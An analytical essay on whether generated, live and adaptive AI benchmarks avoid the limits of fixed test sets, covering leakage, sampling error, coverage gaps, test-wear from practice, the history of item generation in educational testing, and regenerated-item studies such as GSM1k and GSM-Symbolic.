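# Whether procedurally generated and adaptive benchmarks escape the finite-test-set problem

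## What is the finite-test-set problem, and what would count as escaping it?

A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks, with a rule for scoring the answers, that researchers use to compare AI systems. Most benchmarks are fixed lists. *Toward Generalizable Evaluation in the LLM Era*, a 2025 survey by Cao, Hong and colleagues, reports that accuracy on GSM8K, a list of grade-school mathematics problems, rose from 74% to 95% within two years. Such figures are exact measures of performance on the list, but people usually want to use them to judge something broader, such as whether a system can do mathematics, whether it can reason, or even whether it has general intelligence.

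The finite-test-set problem is the objection that no finite list of questions can show how well a system would perform across an endless range of tasks. Two kinds of benchmark seem to offer a way out. Procedurally generated benchmarks use a program to write new questions for every test, and adaptive benchmarks choose or create questions to suit the system under test. The objection combines several claims, and whether these benchmarks escape it depends on what those claims are. In what follows, an *item* is one question or task together with its scoring rule, and the *target domain* is the range of tasks the tester hopes to learn about from the score.

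### The argument

*The Illusion of Mastery*, a 2026 post on the blog of the machine-learning conference ICLR, states the objection in terms of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that could take on the full range of problems people solve. It objects that researchers use "finite sets" to evaluate something "defined by its ability to solve unlimited diverse tasks". Cao and colleagues raise much the same objection from an engineering perspective. Performance keeps rising as developers add data and computing power, while a test set has to stay small enough to run. Cao and colleagues see the open question as "how to leverage a bounded evaluation pipeline to assess an unbounded model capacity".

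Roitblat (2025) states the complaint most bluntly in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*: "general intelligence is general. Benchmarks are specific." But the complaint is older than the current systems. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) made it in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, using a children's story in which a Muppet visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the world, opens a door marked "Everything Else", and finds himself outdoors.

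Set out as premises, the argument runs:

1. A general capability ranges over tasks that no one can list.
2. A score on a fixed set of items is evidence only about the source of those items.
3. So no fixed set measures a general capability.

As it stands, the conclusion doesn't follow, because a finite sample can support conclusions about a much larger population. A pollster can learn a good deal about millions of voters from a thousand of them. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) defends benchmarks in this way, arguing that nobody can test a system on every possible input, so a benchmark approximates that impossible test with examples that are representative enough. The argument therefore needs the further premise that no source available to testers represents the whole range of possible inputs. This is plausible, since testers have no list of all the problems a mind can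 be given that they could sample from as a pollster samples from an electoral roll.

Raji and colleagues' evidence supports this repaired version better than the original. ImageNet, the photograph-recognition benchmark they examine, had 20 times the categories and 100 times the images of its popular predecessors, and people took its size as a sign of generality. Raji and colleagues object that designers assemble such collections from what is easy to get, instead of choosing items systematically or working from a theory of the ability being tested. A larger collection assembled in the same way would have the same fault.

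Opponents of the argument mostly dispute the second premise. In a 2026 podcast from Epoch AI, a research organisation that builds benchmarks, Greg Burnham argues that, barring outright cheating, a high score on GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-level science questions, does support a conclusion about other questions like those. His colleague Tom Adamczewski agrees, but asks what counts as "like". He says that in 2020 he would have expected a system that could answer half of such questions to have far larger economic effects than the world saw. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) propose redefining generality as breadth and reliability of performance over many tasks. This makes it a matter of degree that testers can measure, though someone still has to choose the tasks.

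Roitblat's second argument, which people easily confuse with the first, is that a correct answer doesn't reveal the method behind it, so success on any test is compatible with memory or a narrow trick. If he is right, even an infinite test would have this problem. Because the objection is to inferring causes from scores, changing how test items are supplied can only partly address it, by making some of the tricks harder to use.

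### Four complaints in one

Suppose a company wants to know whether an AI system can do the arithmetic in its accounts. It writes 100 word problems, each solved by adding, subtracting or multiplying two positive whole numbers. One reads: "A crate holds 48 bottles. How many bottles do 17 crates hold?" Four things can go wrong with the score.

The crate problem and its answer, 816, may appear on a website and then enter the system's training data. The system can then reproduce 816 without multiplying. This is *leakage*, also called contamination in the technical literature. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination*, count an item as leaked if the training data contains an exact copy or a light rewording of it. They acknowledge that including rewordings is disputed, because it is hard to tell a system that recalls a reworded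 problem from one that solves it.

The 100 problems are also a sample of all the problems the same authors could have written to the same recipe. If the system would get 80% of all those problems right, its score on a random 100 will fall between about 72% and 88% in roughly 95% of samples. The chance difference between its score and 80% is *sampling error*, which can reverse a ranking. The ICLR post describes two models that are equally good overall but strong in different areas, and a small test that happens to favour one model's strengths.

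The company's accounts also contain percentages, refunds, negative balances and invoices with a missing line. The recipe leaves these out, so none of the 100 problems includes them. A model could get a perfect score on the test and still fail on all of them. The *coverage gap* is the part of the target domain that the source of items does not reach, and writing another 10,000 problems to the same recipe would not narrow it.

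The last complaint is that developers train for a test once it matters. Suppose no item has leaked, but the developer has seen the format and trains the system on a million home-made problems about two whole numbers. The score rises to 99, but the system handles invoices no better than before. I'll call this *wear through practice*, where a test loses its meaning although its items are still secret. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, think the danger comes with benchmarking itself, since a task precise enough for automatic scoring is also "specified precisely enough to optimize for". They point out that Harbor, a leading platform for running evaluations, is also a platform for training. They also list five prominent benchmarks, including the programming test SWE-Bench and the puzzle test ARC-AGI, whose makers or others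 released successors within two years. This is weaker evidence of wear than it looks, because scores can also near the maximum when systems have really improved, and a list of successors can't separate the two causes.

### Where changing tests get their items

The simplest way to keep a test fresh is to replace the list with a rule. Take the crate problem and blank out its numbers: "A crate holds [  ] bottles. How many bottles do [  ] crates hold?" The result is a *template*. A short program can fill the blanks with numbers from 2 to 99 and multiply them to get the answer. A *seed*, which is just an arbitrary number that the tester supplies, settles which pair the program picks, so that the same seed always gives the same problem. The program is a *generator*, and one can write it as a function

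G(s) = (q, a),

where s is the seed, q the question and a its answer. Perhaps G(7) is the problem with 31 bottles and 12 crates, together with the answer 372. The *support* of the generator is the set of all items it can produce. Here that is 98 × 98 = 9,604 problems. The notation makes the coverage gap easy to state: it is whatever lies in the target domain and outside the support.

Ren, Han and colleagues (2026), in *A²utoLPBench*, built a far more capable generator for linear programming, the mathematics of maximizing a quantity such as profit under a set of limits. Their program works backwards from the answer. It first draws the optimal plan x, a table of coefficients A and some positive weights λ, then computes limits b = Ax and payoffs c = Aᵀλ. These choices guarantee that no permitted plan beats x, because any plan y within the limits has Ay ≤ b, so its payoff cᵀy = λᵀAy is at most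 λᵀb = λᵀAx = cᵀx. Each problem therefore comes with its answer, without needing a solver or a human marker to supply it. A language model then turns the numbers into a word problem.

Programs are one of five sources of new test items. Another is newly published material, which a *live benchmark* uses to regularly replace its old items. LiveCodeBench, which Cao and colleagues describe, gathers new problems from programming-contest sites and labels each with its release date, so that a tester can use only problems published after a given system's training ended. LiveBench similarly draws on mathematics contests, research papers and news.

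In *adversarial collection*, people, rather than a generator, write the test examples. On the platform Dynabench, annotators interact with a current model and try to write examples that it gets wrong.

In *adaptive selection*, a test picks the next item from a stock based on the answers so far, as some school and university entrance tests do. In *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026) used nine reference models to grade the difficulty of their items. For each new model, they search for items that it passes about half the time, because they think items it always or never passes provide little information. When a model is too strong or too weak for the stock, their procedure adds items.

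The fifth supplier is another AI system. Cao and colleagues distinguish models that rewrite existing items into harder variants from models that write new questions. In one scheme of the second type, the designers give a language model thousands of descriptions of fields of knowledge and ask it to write questions on each, then deeper follow-up questions.

### The reply, and where the limit may have gone

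Makers of generated tests can reply that they avoid the finite-test-set problem because they have no fixed set. Ren and colleagues say that they ship a generator "instead of a corpus", and they list their supply of items as ∞ in a comparison with two older benchmarks of 287 and 863 problems. The ICLR post goes further, claiming that an unbounded stream of new tasks makes rote memorization "mathematically impossible".

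Their example doesn't support that. They imagine a video-game level with five features, such as the number of monsters and the enemies' health, and ten settings for each, which gives 100,000 different levels. This is a great improvement on a hundred hand-made levels, and it does make memorization much harder, as they say. But a developer could generate all 100,000 in an afternoon and train on every one. If a system had been trained on a random half of them, about half of any newly generated test would be repeats.

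The *relocation objection* raises a deeper problem. It holds that a test with endless items is still limited because the procedure that produces them is fixed and finite, so the limit has only moved from the list of items to the design of the procedure. François Chollet, who created ARC-AGI, has made a version of this objection to fixed generators. Ren and colleagues' design is easy to inspect. A tester can set the number of variables and constraints, the ranges of the coefficients and the scale of the weights. Whatever the settings, every item is a linear program with all its numbers given explicitly, and no seed will produce a problem in which the solver must work out which quantities matter.

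The ICLR post concedes that generated tests "still heavily rely on human priors to pick variables". People used to choose the individual examples, and now they choose what may vary between them. This choice matters because changing only a problem's story can produce a new item without new difficulty. The post reports that language models did equally well on a scheduling problem whether it was about a card game or a computer's operating system. The size of a support can therefore be a poor guide to its variety. Roitblat gives the limiting case of a pocket calculator, which can solve a near-infinite number of problems.

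One can put the same question to all five kinds of test.

| Supplier of items | What changes | What people settled beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Program | numbers, layouts, structures | the rules, which features vary, and their ranges |
| Live source | the problems and events of recent months | which publications to use, and which questions have checkable answers |
| Human adversary | whatever the annotators think up | the format, the instructions, the model to fool |
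| Adaptive selection | which items a system gets, and in what order | the starting stock, the scale of difficulty, the search procedure |
| AI author | questions and follow-ups | the prompt, the topics, the model that writes |

The objection applies to every row, since the last column is never empty, but a finite design doesn't by itself show that a benchmark fails to escape the problem. A finite procedure can generate infinitely many problems, as the rules of addition do. The objection succeeds only if the problems a procedure can generate fall short of the target domain in some way that matters, and this has to be shown case by case. The rows also differ in how much the design fixes in advance. The settings of Ren and colleagues' program determine everything it can ever produce, whereas a decision to collect next year's contest problems leaves their content to people who haven't written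 them yet.

### Degrees of escape

Because the four complaints are separate, a test can answer one and leave another standing, and each needs its own standard.

A test avoids leakage if neither its items nor close rewordings of them were in the training data. Ren and colleagues note that their 256 published problems may leak like any others, and advise testers to generate new ones from seeds chosen after a system's training ended. But new seeds are more likely to reproduce old items when the generator can produce only a small number of distinct ones. Chen and colleagues suggest measuring this with the *collision rate*, the share of items that two independently generated versions of a test have in common.

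A test escapes sampling error, for practical purposes, once the margin of error is smaller than the difference the tester cares about. With 10,000 arithmetic problems instead of 100, the margin in the earlier example shrinks from about eight points to less than one. This statistical guarantee requires independent draws and covers only the kinds of problems the generator can produce. It also assumes that the answer key is right. The ICLR post treats mistakes in generated items as a separate "system error", which a larger test does not reduce. Such mistakes can be common. Chen and colleagues cite a check of one benchmark of AI-written reading questions that found about 10% of the items were unfaithful to their source or unanswerable.

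There are two ways to close a coverage gap. One is to widen the support to cover the target domain, with roughly the right weight on each part; the company could add refunds, percentages and defective invoices to its generator. The other is to show that scores on the support predict performance outside it. Burnham sketches such a test in the Epoch AI podcast. It would use one hidden benchmark of dull office work and another of video games, and check whether systems improve on both at the same time. He cautions that a laboratory may have happened to buy training tasks resembling one of the hidden sets. Only partial escape is realistic, and a claim to it should name the tasks it covers.

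Wear through practice is the hardest of the four to judge from the test alone, because the standard is that the score should still track performance in the target domain after developers have trained on this kind of task. A generator could make the problem worse, since it gives developers access to unlimited practice material, and the ICLR post recommends feeding the results back into training. That need not be a fault. Suppose the system's score on crate problems climbs from 80 to 99. If its handling of real invoices improves as well, practice has taught it some arithmetic and the score still tracks what it was meant to measure. If its handling of invoices stays the same, the test has worn out, even if many seeds remain unused.

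## What do unlimited fresh items prove, and about which tasks?

Any set of items a tester generates is a tiny part of what a good generator could have produced. This does little harm, because the accuracy of a random sample depends on its size and hardly at all on the size of the pool it was drawn from.

### Sampling from an endless supply

Let p be the chance that a system correctly answers an item made from a random seed. This is its true score on the support, with each item counted as often as the generator tends to produce it. A tester can't observe p, but can generate n items independently and record the share that the system gets right, written p̂. In 1963 the statistician Wassily Hoeffding proved a limit on how likely the two are to differ by a given amount ε:

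P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

For 95% confidence, setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for ε gives ε = √(ln 40 / 2n). With n = 10,000, this is √(3.69 / 20,000), or about 0.014. So if a system answers 9,100 of 10,000 items correctly, the tester can be 95% confident that its true score is within about 1.4 points of 91%.

The formula does not depend on the size of the support. Each item is like the toss of a weighted coin that lands heads with probability p, whether p describes nine thousand problems or infinitely many. If the support is small enough, the tester can even eliminate sampling error by giving the system every problem, as would be possible with the crate generator's 9,604. Hoeffding's margin is wider than the margin of less than a point in the previous section because it holds for any score, while the earlier one came from an approximation for a system scoring about 80%.

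A sample of fresh items measures how often a system fails on what the generator produces. If the system gets all 10,000 items right, the tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 0.03%. If the generator can produce infinitely many different items, that 0.03% may still contain infinitely many of them, and they may all be of one kind. A kind of problem that comes up on average once in 10,000 draws has a 37% chance of not appearing in the test.

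The generator's design determines which kinds of item are rare. In the crate problem both numbers run from 2 to 99, so only 64 of the 9,604 pairs have both numbers below ten. A system that got all 64 of these single-digit products wrong and everything else right would score 99.3%. A tester who anticipates this can draw a separate sample of small-number problems. If a generator can produce infinitely many different items, some must be rarer than others, because equal chances couldn't add up to one. For example, a generator that writes sums of any length has to make very long sums rare, and some finite set of sums will account for 99% of its output.

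### When 5,000 items count as 200

Hoeffding's bound assumes that the items are independent draws, which may not be true of a test built from templates. Suppose the company's testers write 100 templates and fill each one 50 times, as in GSM-Symbolic, a templated version of the GSM8K problems. A system that misunderstands the wording of a template about weekly wages will probably get most of that template's 50 instances wrong, and after the first few failures the rest add little information.

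The repetition does no harm if the testers only want the score on these 100 templates, which they can estimate as precisely as they like by adding instances. But the company mainly wants to know how the system does on word problems of this kind, including those with wordings that nobody on the team thought of. For that purpose, the sample size is the number of templates, which stays at 100 however many instances the testers generate.

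One can work out the cost by splitting the variation in the system's item scores into two parts. Let A be the variance between templates, which arises because the system finds some of them harder than others, and let B be the variance between instances of the same template. With k templates and m instances of each, the variance of the average score is

A/k + B/(km).

Extra instances shrink only the second term. To shrink the first, someone has to write more templates.

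Now let r = A/(A + B). This is the correlation between two instances of one template. It is 0 when the system's successes are no more alike within a template than across templates, and 1 when the system always gets all of a template's instances right or all of them wrong. Dividing the variance of a single item, A + B, by the variance of the average gives the *effective number of items*, meaning the number of fully independent items that would give the same accuracy:

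km / (1 + (m − 1)r).

With 100 templates, 50 instances each and r = 0.5, this is 5,000 / 25.5, or about 196. As m grows, the result approaches but never exceeds k/r, which is 200 here. The table below uses the same r and gives the 95% margin for a system that scores about 80%.

| Templates | Instances of each | Items in the test | Effective number | Margin, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 7.8 |
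| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 182 | 5.8 |
| 100 | 50 | 5,000 | 196 | 5.6 |
| 100 | no limit | no limit | 200 | 5.5 |
| 500 | 2 | 1,000 | 667 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2.5 |

A tester who treated the 5,000 items as independent would report a margin of error of 1.1 points when the correct margin is 5.6. A thousand items from 500 templates give a more precise score than any number of items from 100 templates. The choice of templates affects comparisons between systems less than it affects single scores, as long as every system gets the same templates, because a template that is hard for all of them lowers all their scores.

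The value 0.5 is only an illustration. Testers have to estimate r for each system from its results on each template, and it will vary with the kind of mistake the system makes. If the errors are slips in multiplication, they will be scattered across templates and r will be low, but if they come from misreading the story, r will be high and putting new numbers into the same template will be of little use.

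The formula also treats the 100 templates as a random draw from all the templates the testers might have written, although nobody selected them at random. Educational psychologists argued over this assumption in the 1960s. A larger uncertainty would remain even if the assumption were true.

### The tasks that no seed produces

Suppose the company's generator represents 60% of its accounting work faithfully, with the right mix of easy and hard problems. The other 40% consists of refunds, missing lines and whatever else the generator cannot produce. A system scores 95% on the generated items. If u is its unknown score on the rest, its score on the whole target domain is

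0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × u.

Since u can be anything from 0% to 100%, the whole score lies anywhere from 57% to 97%.

Generating more items hardly changes this range. With 10,000 items, Hoeffding's margin on the 95% is 1.4 points, which can move each end of the range by 0.8 points. With a million, each end can move by 0.08 points. The 40-point gap between the ends remains, because it comes from the share of the domain that no seed reaches.

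The generated items could also rank two systems in the wrong order. Suppose a second system scores 90% on these items, five points behind the first. It would still be better at accounting overall if it beat the first by more than 7.5 points on the remaining 40% of the work.

A small sample of items from outside the generator would help far more. If the company took 100 random cases of the missing kind from its own files, it would know u to within about 14 points, and the uncertainty in the whole score would fall from 40 points to roughly 12. This works because the company has files to draw from, but someone who wants to measure "mathematical reasoning" has no such archive.

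The range from 57% to 97% is a worst case. Skills tend to go together, and a person who gets 95% of one kind of arithmetic right seldom gets none of another kind right. But the generated items do not establish that a particular test-taker's skills go together, and for software the lower end is quite possible. A ten-line program that finds the two numbers in a crate problem and multiplies them would get every crate problem right but could not solve any invoice problem.

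### A catalogue of all possible questions

School testing ran into these difficulties long before AI did. *Randomly Parallel Tests*, an annotated bibliography by Foster and Palmer from the testing company Caveon, traces the statistical side to Frederic Lord of the American test publisher ETS. In a 1953 report for the US Navy's research office, Lord imagined giving the same people many forms of a test, each a random sample from a common population of items. A score on any one form would then estimate the score on the whole population, with a calculable error. The bibliography also records two objections that Lee Cronbach and two colleagues noted in 1963: testers usually describe the population vaguely, and in practice they never draw items strictly at random.

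In 1965 the psychologist Jane Loevinger argued that the possible items for a test don't form a population. The members of a population can in principle be indexed, she held, even if the index never ends, but nobody can conceive of an index of all possible test items because no principle generates them. If she was right, a margin of error for "all items that measure verbal ability" has no meaning, however carefully someone computes it.

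McDonald (2003), in *Behavior Domains in Theory and in Practice*, defends the idea of an infinite population of items but accepts much of this criticism. He argues that most of the mathematics of testing needs such a population, because without one there is no fixed quantity for a test score to estimate. The alternative he sees is a "vicious particularism" in which adding or removing a single item changes what the test measures. But he insists that the tester must have a rule for deciding what belongs, and must be able to imagine writing more items that satisfy it. His counterexample is a test on the keys of Beethoven's symphonies. There are nine, and no one can write a tenth item. (Haydn's 104 symphonies, he allows, may be close enough to infinity.)

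McDonald also explains why writing items differs from sampling them, even with a clear rule. He conjectures that people write their best items first, and that later ones are likely to be weaker, fit the definition less clearly, and form their own clusters. This applies directly to the 100 templates above. If the first hundred that came to mind differ systematically from the next thousand, the true error is larger than the effective-number formula implies, and estimating r from the first hundred can't detect the difference.

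### Item forms

The most direct answer to Loevinger was to supply the generating principle she said was missing. In 1968 H. G. Osburn proposed drawing test items at random from an explicitly defined universe, which would be defined using *item forms*. Foster and Palmer quote a paper he wrote with D. M. Shoemaker a year later, which defines an item form as a "principle or procedure for generating a subclass of items having a definite syntactical ...", meaning a template and the rules for filling it. The paper described a computer program that generated items this way.

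Hively, Patterson and Page put the idea into practice in *A "Universe-Defined" System of Arithmetic Achievement Tests* (1968). According to Foster and Palmer's summary, they wrote their tests for the Job Corps, a US federal programme that gave trainees basic education and work experience. They divided arithmetic into classes of problem and wrote an item form for each. They then made each trainee's test by taking one random item from each form (m = 1 in the formula above) and shuffling the order.

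Part of their motive was leakage. Trainees had been skipping the lessons, taking the fixed test, asking what they had got wrong and immediately taking it again. Fresh items stopped them from memorizing the answers. Foster and Palmer call the measurement results mixed. The tests were highly reliable, but there were concerns about how well the scores generalized to the domains they were supposed to represent. Even in arithmetic, where rules for making problems are easy to write, dividing the subject into item forms did not guarantee that a score represented a whole class of problems.

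Educational testers now call this work *automatic item generation*. Foster and Palmer think it failed to spread in the 1970s mainly because computers weren't up to it, and they believe those obstacles have gone. Their company sells generated items, so they have a reason to be optimistic, but they are plainly right on one point. A program that picks seeds at random samples its items at random, which Cronbach and his colleagues said never happened in practice. The program only partly answers the other objection, that the population of items is vague, because it defines exactly which items it can generate but leaves a subject like "arithmetic" as vague as it was in 1963.

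Rules can also generate questions outside arithmetic, though some of the questions are poor. In 1970 John Bormuth proposed generating reading questions by transforming the sentences of a text. Given "The treaty ended the war in 1648", fixed grammatical rules yield "What ended the war in 1648?" and "When did the treaty end the war?" In *Issues of Validity for Criterion-Referenced Measures*, a 1980 review of tests that measure students against a defined body of content, Linn calls this one of the most comprehensive attempts to put achievement testing on a theoretical footing. But he reports that when Paul Diederich applied the rules, some of the questions were rather meaningless and others looked trivial compared with those of experienced writers. A sentence such as "This made matters worse" would become "What made matters worse?", with the answer "this".

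A later refinement used word frequency to pick out the most informative sentences. Linn thinks this helped, but may still have excluded many questions that most judges would consider better tests of understanding. Bormuth's rules therefore missed some of the questions that had made people want to test reading in the first place. Linn adds that completely specified domains were scarce and mostly narrow, with arithmetic computation still the main example, and that some people thought it hopeless to specify any nontrivial domain completely.

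### Two steps from a score to a claim

Cronbach himself responded by making the argument about populations more precise. In *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972), he and three colleagues set out *generalizability theory*. They wrote in the preface that the standard theory of error, which treated error as a single quantity, was "just a little too tidy to describe the perverse behavior of real data". They instead treated a score as one of many observations that the tester would have accepted equally well, with other items, on another day or from another marker, and estimated how much each of these choices contributed to the variation in scores.

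In the simplest case, as McDonald sets it out, the score of person i on item j is

X = μ + D + T + E,

where μ is the overall average, D is the easiness of the item, T is the person's standing on whatever the items measure in common, and E is what remains, mainly the odd interaction between this person and this item. As the number of items grows, the interactions tend to cancel, and the average approaches the score the person would get on the whole domain. A tester first runs a trial to estimate the size of each part, then uses the estimates to decide how many items, markers or occasions the real test needs.

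The split between A and B above is a small example of this calculation. For a generated AI benchmark, one could add other sources of variation, such as the wording of the instructions or randomness in a model's answers between runs. The results can show testers where to direct their effort. If most of the variation lies between templates, they should write more templates instead of generating more instances. But someone still has to state which observations would have been equally acceptable, and the calculation depends on the assumption that the actual observations are a fair sample of these. It answers Loevinger's objection only where someone can specify that set of acceptable observations.

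The measurement theorist Michael Kane later separated two inferences that people often treat as one. A tester *generalizes* from the items on the test to other items of the same kind, made and given under the same conditions. The tester *extrapolates* from performance on that kind of item to performance on other tasks, such as using arithmetic at work. Generalization rests on sampling and on studies of the kind Cronbach designed. Extrapolation needs different support, such as an analysis showing that both tasks require the same skills, or data showing that people who do well on one do well on the other.

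Hoeffding's bound and the effective number of items apply only to generalizing. A tester who has generalized perfectly but has no evidence for extrapolating is still left with the range from 57% to 97%. Kane also noticed that improving one step can weaken the other. Standardizing the items lets a tester predict more precisely from a score on some items to a score on others, but it may also make the items less representative of the variety in the real task. For example, a tester could get a very small margin of error by limiting the generator to the crate problem.

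Linn gives two examples of how soon extrapolation begins. The first is dividing a two-digit number by a number from 2 to 9. There are only 720 such problems, so a tester could list them all, but would still have to choose a format, such as 42 ÷ 7, 42/7 or "42 divided by 7". A study that Linn cites found that seemingly minor changes of format could substantially alter scores. Even a test of all 720 problems could therefore lead a tester to conclude that a student can't divide, when the student would have succeeded in another format.

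The other example comes from a study of American schools that tested whether pupils could identify common geometric figures. In a sample of children aged about ten, 73% correctly answered a multiple-choice item on the square and 67% correctly answered one on the rectangle. When an interviewer asked pupils to draw the shapes, 93% drew a satisfactory square and 87% a satisfactory rectangle. The rectangle item showed a figure inside a larger one and named it by the letters at its corners, and the interviews indicated that this notation confused the children. One child thought the answers were words and the task was to find the word hidden in the picture.

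A generator could have produced endless figures of that type, with new shapes and letters each time. The average score would have become very precise, but it would still have understated what the children knew.

### What a domain defined by rule is good for

The people who built such tests replied that a rule at least makes the claim exact. Linn attributes the clearest version of this reply to Harris, Pearlman and Wilcox (1977). They held that a tester should draw items at random from a universe that exists "either implicitly or actually" and infer only what sampling theory allows, namely that the share of correct answers is an unbiased estimate of the share of the universe that the student can handle. A critic who thinks the universe is too narrow can read the rule and point to what is missing. A list of questions that a committee chose by judgement has no stated universe to criticize, and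 nobody can calculate a margin of error for anything beyond the list.

Publishing a benchmark's generator, as Ren and colleagues did for their linear programs, helps because it lets people argue about the coverage gap by pointing to cases.

Linn nevertheless thinks that Harris and his colleagues claimed slightly too much with the word "handle". A student may score badly because of time pressure or because he isn't trying. Strictly, the sample supports only a claim about how he would do on the remaining items under the same conditions. The same restriction applies to a model tested with one set of instructions and one limit on answer length. Linn's more serious doubt is whether anyone will settle for such a modest claim. Teachers use a low score to assign remedial lessons, which assumes that the student will do better with them than without them, and no amount of sampling from the domain supports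 that assumption. People who choose a model for their accounts because of its score on word problems also rely on an assumption that sampling doesn't support.

A clearly defined domain can still be broad. Linn's best example is the Degrees of Reading Power test, in which a few common words are removed from prose passages and readers choose the right ones to fill the gaps. Its scores describe how difficult a text someone can understand, which is much broader than what most item forms covered. The breadth comes largely from using continuous prose instead of sentences with blanks for names and numbers. This suggests that the trade-off between exactness and breadth is less strict than the history of item forms implies, at least where suitable material already exists.

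Linn also describes Cronbach's proposal for checking how much a definition settles, in which two independent teams each build a test from the same written specification and then compare results. For generated benchmarks, the teams would each write a generator from the same description of, say, arithmetic word problems. If a system scored 90% on one and 70% on the other, the description would have left much of the difficulty to the programmers' choices. Running each generator for a million seeds would pin down each score to a fraction of a point, but it would not remove the 20-point difference.

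## What have regenerated items revealed about language models?

A tester who suspects that a benchmark score is inflated can remake the items and run the test again. If the new items differ from the old ones only in that no developer could have seen them, a lower score means the old one was inflated. In practice, the items always differ in other ways too. A score can also fall because the new items are harder or faulty, or by chance, and the studies vary widely in how well they rule out these explanations.

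### Writing a second GSM8K

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, hired people to write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 word problems designed to match GSM8K. No language model helped to write them. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems that took a certain number of steps and wrote a new one that took the same number. Other workers solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded problems whose answers disagreed. This check cut 2,108 problems to 1,419. The team later dropped more problems so that the sizes of the answers matched GSM8K's, since models do worse with large numbers.

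They then checked whether GSM1k was as hard as GSM8K. Nineteen people tried to pick out one GSM1k problem mixed with four from GSM8K and succeeded 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. Fourteen others solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes and 4.4 from GSM1k. Two models trained on data from before GSM8K appeared also did about equally well on both sets, but this check is weak because models that old could solve few such problems.

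Some newer models scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems at almost every model size, while the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic showed little or no drop. For a model that scores about 80% on both sets, sampling error alone can produce a difference of about three points. A two-point drop in one model therefore means little, but chance is unlikely to explain the largest drops or a consistent drop across a whole family.

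Leakage explains only part of the drop in scores on new items. Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K, which should be higher if the model had trained on it. The rank correlation between this probability and the size of the drop was only 0.36. One model with a large drop assigned the text a fairly low probability, while the Llemma models, whose public training data contain a few GSM8K problems, hardly dropped. Zhang and colleagues suspect that some developers collected training problems resembling the benchmark, or chose which version of a model to release by its GSM8K score. Either could raise GSM8K scores without leakage, and comparing old items with new ones can't separate these effects from leakage.

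The drop also doesn't mean that the models were only reciting. Phi-2 lost 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems.

GSM1k is a fixed list and can leak like any other. It was kept private at first, with a promise to publish it by June 2025 at the latest. Anyone who wants to repeat the test after that has to pay people to write another thousand problems, which is a good reason to generate them with a program instead.

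### New numbers in old problems

*Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap* (Srivastava, Annarose and colleagues, 2024) turned problems from the MATH benchmark into small programs that generate new versions. MATH has 5,000 test problems, mostly harder than GSM8K's. One asks for the probability that the two E's in SIXTEEN are not next to each other when the letters are shuffled. The answer is 5/7, and for any word of n letters with exactly two E's it is (n − 2)/n, so a program can make up a string of letters with two E's and compute the answer. GPT-4 solved the original but only one of three new versions.

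Srivastava and colleagues converted 2,060 problems, chosen to cover those that 13 current models could solve in their original form. They counted a problem as solved only if the model got the original and all three new versions right. Under this rule, GPT-4's score fell from 1,299 problems to 541, a loss of 58%. This was the smallest loss of any model, and the largest was 80%. They call the loss the "reasoning gap" and treat it as a measure of memorization.

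The scoring rule makes these losses look much worse than those on GSM1k. It counts problems that a model solves in the original form but fails in a new version, and never the reverse, because a problem failed in the original form can't count. Any solver who makes random mistakes will therefore show a gap, even without memorizing anything. Suppose a student who has never seen the problems gets each version right with probability 0.8. She scores 80% on the originals but gets all four versions right only 0.8⁴ = 41% of the time, a 49% drop that would be reported as a "reasoning gap".

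Random slips can't be the whole explanation, though, because they would make the gap grow with each new version, in the student's case from 20% to 36% to 49%. Srivastava and colleagues found that the gap was near its final value after one version and had nearly stopped growing by the third. So the models mostly failed the same problems every time. That could happen if they had memorized the original answers, but also if the new versions were harder or broken.

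Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that their programs occasionally produced numbers of ten or more digits, and that the automatic marking rejected correct answers left in a form such as "9 choose 2". They also used simple prompts, and expect that better ones would shrink the gap between scores on the original and new problems. In the code they print for one problem, the question describes a spinner with "four equal sections", but the program can add more labels without changing the word "four", so some versions contradict themselves. GPT-4 replied "NO SOLUTION" to all three new versions, as its instructions told it to do when it didn't know the answer. Srivastava and colleagues took this as a sign that its success on the original was spurious, but it may have been a reasonable response to a defective question.

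Individual cases can be better evidence of memorization than the overall gap. One MATH problem concerns Euler's polynomial n² − n + 41, famous for producing primes, and asks for the first n at which two successive values share a factor. Some models gave the right answer, 41, but none could solve the versions with other numbers. In another problem, the equation √(3x + 6) = x + 2 has the solutions −2 and 1, but the answer key wrongly lists only 1, and some models also gave only 1. Even this isn't conclusive, because a student who squares both sides to get 3(x + 2) = (x + 2)² and then divides by x + 2 will lose the same solution without having seen the key.

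In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) used a simpler score, the average share of correct answers. They made templates from 100 GSM8K problems and filled each one 50 times to produce 50 parallel tests of 100 items, then ran the tests on 25 models. They kept the numbers close to the original ranges, read ten samples from each template, and rechecked any question that fewer than two models answered correctly.

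Mirzadeh and colleagues emphasize how far scores varied between the 50 tests. Gemma2-9B's best and worst results were more than 12 points apart, and Phi-3.5-mini's about 15. They see this as a sign of fragile reasoning because every version requires the same steps. But if a solver had an independent 80% chance of getting each item right, sampling error alone would typically put its best and worst scores across 50 such tests about 18 points apart. The spread is therefore evidence only that the models make mistakes, which was already clear from their average scores.

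A more telling result is that 21 of the 25 models scored higher on the original 100 problems than on the average of the new tests. By chance, about half would. But the 25 results aren't independent, because every model took the same 100 originals. If those happened to be slightly easier than their variants, most models would score higher on them. A timed comparison with people, like the one for GSM1k, would help show whether the originals were easier.

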